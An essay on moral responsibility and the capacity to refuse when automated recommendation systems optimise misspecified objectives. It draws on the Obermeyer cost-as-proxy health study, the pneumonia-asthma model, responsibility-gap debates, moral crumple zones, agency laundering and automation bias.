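# Responsibility and the ability to refuse when automated recommendations pursue the wrong objective

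## What does it mean for a recommendation to pursue the wrong objective?

Many institutions now use software to advise their staff on decisions. A judge setting bail may see a score for the chance that the defendant will miss a court date. A caseworker may see a computed level of need for someone applying for home care, and a doctor may see a list of patients in order of risk. A recommendation here is a score, a classification or a proposed action that the person should consider before deciding. The person keeps the formal power to decide. California law covers roughly the same kind of software. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2575* (2026), an analysis of a health care bill, cites a statutory definition of "automated decision system" that includes software that assists human discretion as well as software that replaces it.

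Recommendation software is built to meet a target that someone specified, and that target can differ from the institution's actual goal. Staff who follow its recommendations can then do harm even though the software is working as designed. Whether they are responsible, and whether they had a real chance to refuse, depends a good deal on at what stage the error arose and who could have noticed it.

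### From a goal to a decision

Many American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complicated illnesses extra attention from nurses and extra appointments. Places are scarce, and the health system's leaders set the goal of giving them to the patients who would benefit most.

Nobody can observe that benefit in advance, so health systems assume that the patients with the greatest needs will gain the most. Need is also hard to observe, so the developer (the organisation that builds the system) picks a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the real goal. In the best-studied case, the proxy was the patient's medical spending in the following year. The developer's engineers then train a model to predict that spending from the previous year's insurance claims. The deployer (the organisation that puts the system to use) typically decides which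 scores trigger which action and what staff see on their screens. Finally, a doctor decides whether to enrol the patient.

By the time a doctor sees a recommendation, several people have made choices that the doctor cannot change during a consultation. One is how to turn a vague goal into a variable that can be predicted, which data scientists call "problem formulation". In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues describe the choice of variable as perhaps the most important decision in building a predictive system. A hospital that buys the system accepts that choice, possibly without discussing it.

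The choice of objective is easy to miss, and where it is made depends on what the institution automates. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan separate three cases in *When is automated decision making legitimate?* In the first, programmers translate written rules into code and have to make judgement calls where the rules are vague, so they end up setting policy without being asked to. In the second, a model learns to imitate past human decisions, as an automated essay grader does, so its target is whatever the earlier graders did. In the third, as in the hospital example, a model learns to predict an outcome that somebody has to choose.

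### Misspecified objectives and their lookalikes

A misspecified objective is a target that differs from what the system's users or the institution want, so that meeting the target better can make outcomes worse. Every proxy differs a little from the thing it stands for, but the difference is harmless as long as progress on one brings progress on the other. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan give the exaggerated example of a coach who picks a track team by the colour of the runners' sneakers. He applies his rule consistently, but it does nothing for the team's chances. Real cases are harder to spot because the proxy usually correlates with the goal, which is why somebody chose it.

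Other faults can produce the same bad recommendation and need different remedies. A model with the right target can make random errors, too high for one patient and too low for the next, which more data or a better model will usually reduce. Or the target and the model may both be fine while the input data is wrong. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe an automated assessment for state-provided caregivers that had a field for foot problems. Because one applicant was an amputee, the assessor recorded no foot problems. Fixing that error required a change to the form but not to the purpose of the assessment.

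People may also object to a recommendation because they disagree with the institution's goal, even when the model serves that goal. If a hospital's directors openly want to cut spending, a model that finds expensive patients may be doing what they intended, and a doctor who objects is objecting to the hospital's purpose. Engineers can't settle that disagreement by retraining the model. Institutions tend to want several things at once, so the line between a wrong target and an unwelcome goal is often blurry, and the care management case is close to that line.

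### Predicting cost in place of need

Obermeyer and colleagues had access to a commercial model's inputs, target and scores, and to the later medical records of the patients it had scored. Outside researchers rarely get this access. The model belonged to a class of tools that, by industry estimates, health systems apply to about 200 million people in the United States each year. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection names the developer as Optum, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group.

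The data came from primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Of these patients, 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as white. The hospital's programme automatically selected patients who scored above the 97th percentile. For those above the 55th, the hospital sent the patient's doctor background information and asked whether the patient would benefit. The model did not use race as an input.

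The researchers compared how ill Black and white patients with the same score turned out to be. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had on average 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that Black patients at a given score had more severe diabetes, higher blood pressure, worse kidney function and more anaemia. These measurements matter because a count of diagnoses is itself a proxy that depends on patients seeing a doctor who records the diagnosis.

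They then ran the same comparison on spending and found almost no gap. In the top 5 per cent of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. Measured against its own target, the model was nearly unbiased. But spending did not reflect illness equally in the two groups. With the number of chronic conditions held constant, Black patients generated about $1,800 less in costs per year. The paper points to barriers such as transport, work and childcare, and to worse treatment by the health system and lower trust in it. *The long road to fairer algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) makes the general point that treatment people cannot get is, by definition, cheaper. A model that predicts spending well will therefore score people who cannot get treatment as if they were healthier.

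To test how much the target mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the same data in the same way, changing only what each one predicted. They then looked at who ranked in the top 3 per cent.

| What the model predicted | Black patients in the top-scoring group | Share of all costs that group accounted for | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
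| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Switching from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients. It also made the model somewhat worse at finding expensive patients, as one would expect. (A more widely quoted figure from the paper, a rise from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent, comes from a different exercise: a simulation that swapped healthier white patients above the cut-off for sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin.)

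The aim of saving money is a weaker defence of the original target than it first seems. The programme existed partly to save money, and the paper grants that this made cost a reasonable choice. But the evidence it cites is that such programmes do not lower every kind of cost. They work mainly by preventing the acute crises that put people in hospital, and they raise some other costs, such as primary care. So even a hospital that cared only about its budget would have had a reason to predict avoidable cost, and that model (the middle row) would have flagged noticeably more Black patients.

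The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million of its own patient records and confirmed the result. It also worked with the researchers on a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at equal scores by 84 per cent. The new target was still an experiment when the study was published in 2019, and the researchers hoped it would be used in a later version of the product.

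Doctors had both the scores and the patients' files when deciding whom to enrol, so they could have corrected for what the model missed. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2 per cent were Black. The researchers calculated that the figure would have been 18.3 per cent if the hospital had filled the places by lottery among patients with similar scores. They say doctors redressed "a small part" of the bias, but this may overstate the doctors' effect, since a gap that size could easily be chance (P = 0.83). Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band of scores would have raised the share to 26.9 per cent, so doctors could have done much more to correct the bias.

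The study shows that having a doctor in the process left the pattern in the scores largely unchanged. It is not a clean measurement of doctors' judgement, because eligibility rules, the location of the practice and other administrative factors also affected who enrolled, and the study could not separate them out.

### Accurate predictions, dangerous advice

The cost model predicted the wrong quantity. A model can also have the wrong objective when it predicts what looks like the right quantity, if that quantity was recorded under conditions that the decision will change.

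*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project from the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. Risk of death was a reasonable proxy for the need for hospital care. The most accurate models were neural networks, but the researchers could not read their inner workings. A less accurate method in the same project produced readable rules, one of which was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia than other patients.

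The rule was true of the data. Hospitals had usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the care worked so well that fewer of them died. The model had in effect estimated

*the chance of death, given this patient's history and the care such patients used to get*,

while the hospital needed

*the chance of death, given this patient's history, if we send the patient home*.

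The two may be close for most patients, but they support opposite decisions for asthmatics. A hospital acting on the first number would have withdrawn the treatment that made it low.

No patient was harmed, because the team kept the neural networks out of the planned clinical trial. They reasoned that the networks must have learned the asthma pattern too. They knew several ways to fix that error but had no way to find others like it in the networks. They instead used logistic regression, a simpler method in which they could see and change the weight on asthma, though it was considerably less accurate on one of the project's datasets. When Caruana and colleagues later fitted a readable model to 14,199 of the project's patients, they found the asthma pattern again, along with two that the original team had not noticed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower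 the risk. The researchers suspected that the cause was again earlier and more aggressive care, but they had not confirmed it.

Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, adds that the unrepaired model is a good one for a health insurer. An insurer wants to know what will happen to patients under the care they normally receive, and under that care patients with asthma do have lower risk. Whether a model is misspecified therefore depends on its use, and a deployer can create the fault by applying a sound model to a decision it doesn't fit.

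### Two patients with the same score

An invented example shows why this kind of fault is hard to catch. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* notes that a Black patient who generates $5,000 in health costs is on average sicker than a white patient who generates the same amount. To build on that comparison, suppose each chronic condition calls for $2,500 of care a year. Patient A has two conditions and gets all the care she needs. Patient B has four but gets only half the care she needs, because she lives far from the clinic and cannot easily leave work. Both patients generate $5,000 in costs.

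| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Chronic conditions | 2 | 4 |
| Cost of the care she needs | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| Share of that care she gets | all | half |
| Actual spending | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Predicted spending | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Prediction error | $0 | $0 |

The model in this example predicts spending perfectly, so an accuracy test that compares predicted with actual spending finds no error for either patient. A larger dataset or a better method could not improve the result. The test does not count the missing $5,000 of care because it was never billed. Real algorithms are also tested this way. Obermeyer and colleagues note that when the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms of this type, including the one they studied, it measured accuracy by how well each predicted cost.

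The example also shows why the errors go in one direction. In this setup, spending equals need multiplied by the share of needed care that the patient gets. That share is at most one, so spending can understate need but never overstate it, and it understates need most for the people with the worst access. If the programme admits anyone with predicted spending above $6,000, a patient with A's access qualifies with three conditions, while a patient with B's access needs five. Random errors would roughly cancel over a thousand patients, with some getting a place they didn't need and others missing out. These errors don't cancel, because spending understates need for every patient with poor access.

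A doctor reading B's file sees four chronic conditions and a middling score, which doesn't look absurd. To recognise the fault, she would have to know that patients with two conditions routinely get the same score, and that those who get it with four routinely struggle to reach a clinic. This pattern is only visible across many patients, and Obermeyer and colleagues needed some 100,000 patient-years of linked records to establish it. The average gap they found at the enrolment cut-off was a single condition, which would look like ordinary variation in one chart.

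This will not hold for every misspecified objective. A doctor who saw "low risk" next to a pneumonia patient with asthma would probably balk, because that single case contradicts something she learned in training. A single recommendation from the cost model would not contradict her training in this way. If B's score fell below the 55th percentile, the hospital would not have prompted her doctor to consider her, so the doctor would have had no recommendation to disagree with.

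### Words for what the doctor does, and for who answers

Suppose the system ranks patient A slightly above patient B and one place is left. Refusing a recommendation means declining to act on it, as a doctor would by sending the ranking back for review. Overriding it means also making a different decision, as she would by enrolling B. If the hospital later judged that override by how much B's care cost, it would be using the same faulty target as the system.

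Suppose instead that she follows the ranking, and B ends up in an emergency ward. A person is responsible for something they did or failed to do if it is fitting to praise them, blame them or demand their reasons for it, though philosophers disagree about what makes this fitting. Accountability means having to explain a decision to others who can impose consequences, such as a hospital's review board. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty.

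The duty to explain, the duty to pay and the blame need not fall on the same party. The doctor might have to explain a ranking to a board even though she did not choose its target or know what it was. A court might order the hospital to pay even if nobody working there deserves much blame. The people who chose cost as the target may work at another company, and may have chosen it years earlier for reasons that seemed sensible. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan observe that software tends to spread accountability this way because, once it is running, nobody in particular seems to have made the decision.

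## When is a person responsible for a decision taken on a machine's advice?

If the doctor gives the last place to patient A and patient B ends up in an emergency ward, her choice helps explain what happened to B, but that alone doesn't make her responsible. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *The Responsibilities of Agents*, borrow the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's example of a ship's captain who gets drunk and wrecks the ship. The captain's job carries a duty to keep the ship safe, and the drinking explains the wreck. Before blaming the captain, they would also want to know that the drinking did not come from a severe illness and that the captain had access to the relevant facts.

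Philosophers often divide that last requirement into two conditions. The knowledge condition is that the person knew, or should have known, the facts that mattered. The control condition is that the person could decide freely and choose among alternatives. The doctor had a duty to B and her choice had an effect, so any dispute will be over what she knew and what she could do.

### Three doctors, one ranking

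Say that three doctors in different hospitals, Lee, Marsh and Novak, each face this choice and each follow the ranking.

Lee could not have known that the target was wrong. The supplier's material calls the score a measure of "risk", nothing on her screen mentions spending, and one patient's chart can't reveal a pattern that appears only across thousands of patients. She therefore has an excuse, but not a justification. According to Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, someone who justifies an act denies that it was wrong, while someone who excuses it admits the wrong and explains why blame would be unfair. Lee can't claim that B should have missed out. B still has a complaint, but Lee shouldn't be blamed.

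Marsh should have known that the score predicts next year's spending, because her hospital had sent round a note explaining this and she deleted it unread. She didn't know it when she made the choice, but her ignorance was her own doing. The case is harder if there was no note and she never asked. Doctors rely on many instruments whose workings they have never looked into, and a hospital where everybody investigated everything would treat few patients. What she ought to have asked probably depends on the stakes, how easily she could have found out, and whether anything looked odd, though reasonable people will disagree about where to draw the line.

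In *What We Informationally Owe Each Other*, Rubel, Castro and Pham describe a clearer failure. Carmen Arroyo wanted her son Mikhail to move into her apartment after an accident in 2015 left him unable to speak, walk or care for himself. The manager of the complex ordered a report from CrimSAFE, CoreLogic's tenant-screening product. The report marked Mikhail as unfit because of a criminal record but gave no date, charge or outcome. He had never been convicted. The manager turned him down. Rubel, Castro and Pham use the case to illustrate what information people in the Arroyos' position have a claim to, but it also counts against the manager, who could see that the report left out everything needed to judge it. Most recommendations, such as a risk score of 62, are not so visibly incomplete.

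Novak had read that the score predicts spending, and he followed it anyway. He knew that it understates need for people who struggle to get treatment, but he didn't know which of his patients those were, so he didn't know that it was wrong about B. He could still use the scores, but he was obliged to open the charts of patients near the cut-off and ask how they get to the clinic. If he did so and still picked the wrong patient, he made an ordinary clinical mistake. If he did nothing, he is to blame, unless someone was putting him under heavy pressure.

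All three doctors could decide who got this one place, but none could change the target, the cut-off, or the rule that kept low-scoring patients from coming up for review. So even Novak answers only for B, and perhaps for some of his other patients, not for everyone the model passed over. Unlike Lee, though, he has something to report, and keeping quiet about the fault once he knows of it is also a choice.

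### The argument for a responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that with certain machines, nobody meets both conditions. They call this a responsibility gap, meaning that someone should answer for a harm but no one qualifies. The term comes from *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), which argues roughly as follows.

1. It is just to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control over it.
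2. With ordinary machines, somebody usually meets this standard. The manual sets out what the machine will do, so an operator who follows it can predict the result and answers for it. If the machine departs from the manual, the manufacturer answers.
3. A machine that keeps learning while in use changes the rules it acts on, so neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict what it will do.
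4. For some of the harm such machines cause, then, nobody can justly be responsible.
5. Society will not give these machines up, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. It strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a great deal of money. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own settings since installation. Matthias allows, in a footnote, that the manufacturer might still be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but treats that as a different point.

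Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asks who is responsible when an autonomous weapon does something that would normally count as a war crime. He considers the programmers, the commanding officer and the machine. He argues, in a passage quoted in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* (Danaher, 2017), that the more autonomous the weapon is, the less fair it is to hold its designers or the officer responsible. The machine can't be held responsible either, because nobody can punish it. Matthias takes the machines as given and wants morality and law to adapt, but Sparrow concludes that armies should not use these weapons, because he thinks someone must be answerable for killing in war.

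The cost model fits the third premise poorly. Its fault lay in its target, and anyone who knew the target could have worried about it beforehand. Matthias also has in mind machines that run where no expert can check them, such as a cancer-detection system for rural areas without a pathologist, whereas a recommendation goes to a person who decides.

Matthias's second premise, that operators take on responsibility because the manual makes the machine predictable to them, is more useful here. By that reasoning, if a hospital gives its doctors a score without telling them what the score predicts, most of the responsibility should stay with the hospital or the supplier.

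### Four kinds of gap

Matthias was mainly concerned with blame. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that people expect several things of a responsible person and that automation can interfere with each separately. The right-hand column applies their categories to the care management programme.

| Gap | What goes missing | How it might arise in care management |
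|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for the harm | Developer, hospital and doctor all acted on information that looked reasonable |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their reasons to one another | The doctor cannot tell B why A came first |
| Public accountability | Officials' explanations to a public body that can question and judge them | The directors of a public hospital must defend a target that a private company chose and will not discuss |
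| Active responsibility | People's awareness of their duty to prevent harm, and their ability and motivation to act on it | An engineer thinks the job ends once the model predicts cost accurately |

These gaps can arise without a machine that learns. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that bureaucracies and companies have always been able to produce them. They also draw on research into public agencies, where caseworkers who met citizens face to face used to have considerable discretion. As agencies automated their decisions, much of that discretion passed to the programmers who turn legislation into software and to data analysts, whose work is harder for the public to see.

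A remedy for one gap can leave another open or move the burden somewhere unexpected. Suppose the hospital prints "predicts next year's spending" beside every score. Doctors can then explain the ranking to patients, which helps with moral accountability. But the label also puts every doctor in Lee's position into Marsh's or Novak's. They become easier to blame for following the score and gain no power over the target.

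### Who else could be responsible?

The most common answer to the gap argument is that someone was responsible earlier. Hart's captain may have been too drunk to steer when the ship struck the rocks, but he was sober when he started drinking. On this view, which philosophers call tracing, responsibility for a later harm derives from an earlier choice that did meet the conditions of knowledge and control. When an objective is misspecified, there is usually such a choice. Somebody picked cost as the objective, somebody at the hospital bought the product, and somebody decided what the doctors would see.

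Responsibility can be traced back to an earlier person only if that person could have foreseen the harm, at least in outline, so it matters when they made the decision. When the hospital in Obermeyer and colleagues' study was using the cost model, between 2013 and 2015, the model's developer could say that the industry judged such tools by how well they predicted cost. That is some excuse, though perhaps a weak one, since seeing the flaw takes no special expertise. A developer who made the same choice after the study came out in 2019 would have much less of an excuse. So there may have been a gap in blame in the early years that closed when the evidence became public.

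Several people may also be responsible for the same decision. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, replies to Sparrow that a military chain of command already provides a setting for working out who is responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. Hospitals and welfare agencies have hierarchies too, but they often buy their software from outside companies. Two parties can each be fully answerable for the same harm, just as two people who steal a piano together are each guilty of the whole theft. People sometimes resist sharing responsibility because they assume that more for the developer means less for the doctor, an assumption Baum and colleagues reject.

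Another proposal is to appoint someone in advance. Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person could accept responsibility for an autonomous system's future actions as a condition of holding a prestigious office, even with no other causal link to those actions. A hospital could similarly name a medical director who answers for every scoring tool in use. Patients would benefit from knowing whom to ask, but it is less clear that signing a document can make anyone blameworthy. A director with no power to change or withdraw the tools would merely be there to take the blame.

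Some philosophers doubt that there is a gap to fill. Johannes Himmelreich, in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), denies Sparrow's claim that commanders lack control over what autonomous weapons do. Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), argues that holding people responsible is a flexible practice that can adapt to new technology. Peter Königs, in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), asks those who fear gaps to state more exactly when they occur and why they matter. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a related position, held by Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, that there will be some gaps in blame but that this is not new. Bridges occasionally collapse even though nobody was careless, and society accepts this when engineers have kept the risk as low as feasible.

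Santoni de Sio and Mecacci answer that bridge engineering has established standards of care and AI does not yet, so the comparison assumes what is in dispute. That seems right about the cost model, whose developer might well have met every industry standard of the time. Still, the sceptics are right about a good deal. When a recommendation pursues the wrong objective, someone chose that objective, and it would be odd to assume that no one is responsible before finding out who chose it and what they knew.

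### Blaming the operator and blaming the tool

In practice, people usually find someone to blame even when no one is properly responsible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, citing earlier work by Danaher, note that the lack of a proper target for blame may encourage people to look for a scapegoat. The nearest candidate is the person who was operating the system.

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied several well-known accidents in automated systems and the press coverage that followed. She found that responsibility could fall on a human operator who had limited control over what the system did. She called this position a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, because the operator takes the blame and this protects the technology's reputation.

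One of the accidents was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve had stuck open. The light on the control panel showed whether the system had sent the valve a signal to close, but the operators took it to show that the valve had closed. The light was only a proxy for the valve's position, and the proxy failed when the valve stuck. The operators made mistakes in what followed, but someone else had designed the panel they were reading.

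An institution can also push blame the other way, onto the tool. Rubel and colleagues call this agency laundering. In their introductory example, which involves no computer, a university department chair wants to abolish a subject and has the authority to do so, but would rather not face its defenders. The chair appoints a committee whose members all want the subject gone, and when people complain, replies that the committee decided.

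On their definition, someone launders their agency when five conditions hold. They are morally responsible for something. They bring in another person, process or device that partly causes the outcome. They present it as neutral, reliable or otherwise fit for the job. In doing so they obscure how much they caused themselves, and as a result they fail to give a proper account of what happened. The last condition matters most. A chair who sets up the committee out of a sincere commitment to democratic government may get the same result, but the reasons that chair gives for delegating are the real ones, so the chair hides nothing.

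Rubel and colleagues give the Houston school district as an example of a misspecified objective. The district used a statistical system called EVAAS to judge its teachers, and dismissed some it deemed ineffective based on their scores. It defended the system as a reliable measure of student progress. Rubel and colleagues reply that student progress is different from one teacher's contribution to it. They cite a 2014 American Statistical Association statement that most studies find teachers have only a marginal effect on the test scores such systems use. The district told teachers they were ineffective although the scores did not show this, and nobody could readily check a score because recalculating one meant recalculating all of them.

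They contrast this with the case of Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin judge sentenced after seeing a score from COMPAS, a tool that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. The judge also gave other grounds, including Loomis's conduct under earlier supervision. Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld the sentence, but it required judges to support any use of such scores with independent factors and barred them from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Rubel and colleagues conclude that the judge therefore remains responsible and there is no laundering. This is a fair reading of the ruling but perhaps generous about what happens in courtrooms, because a judge persuaded by the score can still write down other reasons afterwards. Rubel and colleagues concede that the judge in this case may have done so.

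A crumple zone misplaces blame on a person who had little control, while laundering misplaces it on a device or procedure that can't be responsible for anything. A hospital could do both with the same patient. If B complains about the programme, a spokesperson can say that an objective formula sets the priorities. If B's lawyer calls, the hospital can say that the score is only advice and the doctor always has the final say. Neither statement is false, but both draw attention away from the people who chose the target and bought the product.

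Rubel and colleagues also see this connection, observing that an institution can use a human in the process for laundering just as well as it can use a machine. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026), a report on drone swarms in disaster response, describes how an operator can keep formal responsibility while losing the practical means to interrupt or disagree. An institution can also use the phrase "responsibility gap" as cover. If a toy maker sells a learning robot without testing it properly and then announces that nobody could have predicted a child's injury, Rubel and colleagues would count the announcement as laundering.

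### If she could not have refused

A decision-maker in a crumple zone might say, "I couldn't have refused." Many people would accept this as a complete defence. It relies on the principle that people are responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise.

Harry Frankfurt attacked the principle in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969). In his best-known example, a man called Black wants Jones to do a certain thing and can make him do it, but prefers not to intervene unless he has to. If Black sees that Jones is about to decide against it, he will make sure that Jones decides and acts as Black wishes. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black does nothing. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems just as responsible as he would have been if Black had not been there, because Black had no influence on what he did.

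Critics ask how Black could know in time what Jones will decide. If some earlier sign guarantees the decision, something had already determined it, and philosophers who think determinism rules out responsibility will not agree that Jones is responsible. If no sign guarantees it, Jones could have decided otherwise. The debate continues, but offices do not need to settle it, because software leaves people more options than Black leaves Jones.

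Suppose a caseworker refuses home care to an applicant because the computed score is low and she thinks people exaggerate their needs. Unknown to her, the software would have cancelled any approval within the hour. She could not have got the applicant any care, but she could have decided to try. It makes sense to blame her for the decision and the attitude behind it, but less sense to blame her for the applicant's going without care.

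Frankfurt's paper also deals with threats. Suppose Jones has already decided to do something when someone threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. The threat may excuse him if he acts out of fear instead of for his own reasons, but not if he disregards it and does what he was going to do anyway. Frankfurt draws a narrower principle from cases like these: people are not responsible for what they did if they did it *only because* they could not have done otherwise.

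Threats at work are seldom as absolute as Black's. A nurse whose manager threatens to dismiss her for departing from a computed discharge date can still refuse to follow it. Whether duress excuses her if she complies depends on what she and the patient each stood to lose. Fear of a bad appraisal doesn't excuse sending home someone who is likely to die there, but fear of losing her income might well excuse discharging a patient a few hours early. There is a lot of room for disagreement about the cases in between. Whether or not the nurse is excused, the manager who made the threat is responsible for its consequences.

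Large organisations raise a different difficulty, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson wrote about in 1980 as the problem of many hands. So many people contribute to a decision that it is hard to identify anyone responsible for the result. When a panel of three caseworkers decides by majority and all three follow the score and vote to deny care, each can truthfully say that voting differently would have changed nothing, since the other two votes were enough. But being unable to change the outcome can't be an excuse, because then all three would be excused and nobody would be responsible for a denial they all voted for.

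The panel members at least knew what they were voting on. The problem of many hands is harder when one employee enters the data, another trains the model, a third negotiates the contract and a fourth reads the score, and none of them knows enough about the others' work to see the harm coming. Ignorance may be a good excuse for each of them. It would then make more sense to ask whose job it was to look at the whole process and, if it was nobody's, why.

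The defence "I couldn't have refused" therefore excuses only a person who followed a recommendation because refusing was impossible or would have required a greater sacrifice than anyone could reasonably ask. It does not excuse someone who would have followed it gladly anyway. Being powerless over the outcome limits what a person can be blamed for, but they can still be criticised for their own vote, signature or silence.

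The reduced version is hard to apply in practice. People who follow a recommendation reluctantly leave the same record as people who agree with it, so outsiders can't easily tell them apart. An institution that wants to blame its staff can claim that they agreed, and staff who did agree can claim that they felt trapped. A written objection made at the time would help to distinguish the two cases, if the person had the time and protection to write one.

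### Answering for the target

The people who choose an objective have more control over it than anyone who later reads the score. Bellenguez, Brauner and Tsoukiàs (2024), in *From decision aiding to the massive use of algorithms*, explain why this matters more as software improves, using the example of planning delivery rounds. A dispatcher who looks for the shortest route by hand will rarely find it, so the driver usually keeps some slack for a rest or a proper lunch. An algorithm with the same objective comes much closer to the shortest route and removes that slack. Nobody decided to take away the driver's break. The objective never included it, and the driver had time for it only because the dispatcher's planning was imperfect.

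Bellenguez and colleagues conclude that some of the decision-maker's responsibility moves to the analyst, their word for the person who designs the algorithm. The analyst ought to consider people other than the client, such as the driver. But analysts work in advance and for the general case, while decision-makers know the exceptions from experience. When the two divide the work, nobody deals with some problems because each assumes the other is doing so.

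This suggests modest duties for whoever sets the target. They should tell the people who will use the score what it predicts and where they know it departs from the goal. They should also find out who is likely to be worse off because of the difference. Once the system is running, they need a way to hear from users, who will be the first to see the exceptions. These steps don't guarantee a good target, but they make it harder for the analyst and the doctor each to assume that the other has checked.

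Baum and colleagues think that if harm still follows after a person has done all this, the person can owe an explanation without being to blame. They draw on Maximilian Kiener, one of the paper's authors, who calls this strict answerability, by analogy with criminal offences that require no proof of intention or negligence. A person who is answerable in this sense owes their reasons to the people who have standing to ask for them.

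The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people can answer only for what they had an opportunity to respond to. If nobody could have foreseen the harm, they had no such opportunity and there is nothing to explain. Kiener replies that a person who had no chance to prevent a particular harm when it occurred may still have had an earlier chance to take precautions against harm of that type. That earlier chance is enough to make the person answerable, even if they took proper precautions.

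Baum and colleagues developed this account for a person who sets goals for an AI agent, such as a research leader whose software handles her correspondence. They leave aside cases where an institution is in charge, so applying the account to hospitals and developers goes somewhat beyond it. But the idea of an earlier opportunity closely fits the developer of the cost model, who could take precautions against a wrong target when choosing it. The developer therefore owes B an explanation even if choosing cost in 2013 was an honest mistake.

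Lee seems to owe B an explanation too, though a smaller one. She had little opportunity to guard against a fault that no one had told her about, but she did decide to rely on the score, and B can reasonably ask her why. Answerability could become another crumple zone, because patients will always find it easier to question the doctor in front of them than an engineer at another company. Having to explain someone else's mistake repeatedly is a burden even when no blame comes with it. We can limit this danger by asking Lee only about what was hers to decide. She can answer that she took the score for a measure of illness and has since learned that it measured spending. B should be able to ask the hospital why it used such a score, and the developer why it built the score that way.

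## What does a person need in order to refuse a recommendation?

Novak, the doctor who knew that the score predicted spending, had a reason to doubt the ranking. To act on that doubt, he would also have needed permission to depart from the ranking, time to read the charts, a manager who wouldn't punish him and an enrolment office that would honour his choice. If he lacked these, it is harder to blame him for following the ranking.

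The capacity to refuse has five parts:

1. Grounds for doubt: the person has some reason to think that this recommendation may be wrong.
2. Authority: the rules and the software let the person decline it.
3. Time and an available alternative: the person can check the case and has something better to do instead.
4. Protection from penalty: refusing in good faith doesn't put the person's job, pay or standing at risk.
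5. Effect: the refusal changes what happens to the patient, client or defendant.

### One caseworker, five obstacles

Suppose a county uses software to propose how many hours of home care each client should get per week. Its developer wanted to predict need and used the hours that similar clients received the year before as a proxy. In villages where care agencies can't find staff, clients receive few hours however frail they are. The software proposes 8 hours for a man in one of these villages who needs about 20. A caseworker, Ines, must approve or change that figure.

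Ines may have no reason to doubt the recommendation. If nobody has told her what the software predicts, and the file doesn't mention the staff shortage, 8 hours looks like an ordinary number. Even with full authority and plenty of time, she could still approve it. A general distrust of software wouldn't help much, because it applies equally to every client and she still wouldn't know which figure to change.

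Perhaps she has visited the man and knows that 8 hours is too few, but only a supervisor can change the figure. She can just add a comment to the file. Even if she could change his hours herself, she probably couldn't change the formula, so she would have to spot every other affected client one at a time.

Even if she has the authority to change the figure, she may not have the time. She has thirty files to close by five o'clock, and any change requires a home visit. Or she may have the time but no better option. If refusing the figure means the man waits six weeks without care for a manual assessment, approving 8 hours may be the kindest thing she can do.

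Even if a reassessment takes only a day, a caseworker may accept a recommendation she thinks is wrong because her manager ranks caseworkers by how often they depart from the software and her contract is up for renewal. People sometimes refuse even when it could hurt them, so protection from reprisal isn't strictly necessary for any single refusal. But an institution that relies on its staff to catch errors can't expect all of them to take that risk week after week.

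Finally, Ines might enter 20 hours without fear, but a budget office might then cut the figure back to 8 overnight. Her refusal would be on record, but the man would get the same care as before.

Improving one part may therefore achieve little. If each of the five parts held in nine cases out of ten, and the failures were unrelated, all five would hold in only 59 per cent of cases. Failures probably cluster, since an office short of time is often short of other things too, and this would raise the figure somewhat.

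People can also have good grounds for doubt and not use them. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a flight simulator experiment in which an automated checklist told pilots to shut down the wrong engine during a fire. Three-quarters of them did so, although other cockpit instruments contradicted the advice. A quarter of pilots made the same mistake with a traditional checklist. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice even when other available information contradicts it. Jovchevski and colleagues call it weak when people never look at the contrary evidence and strong when they see it and follow the advice anyway.

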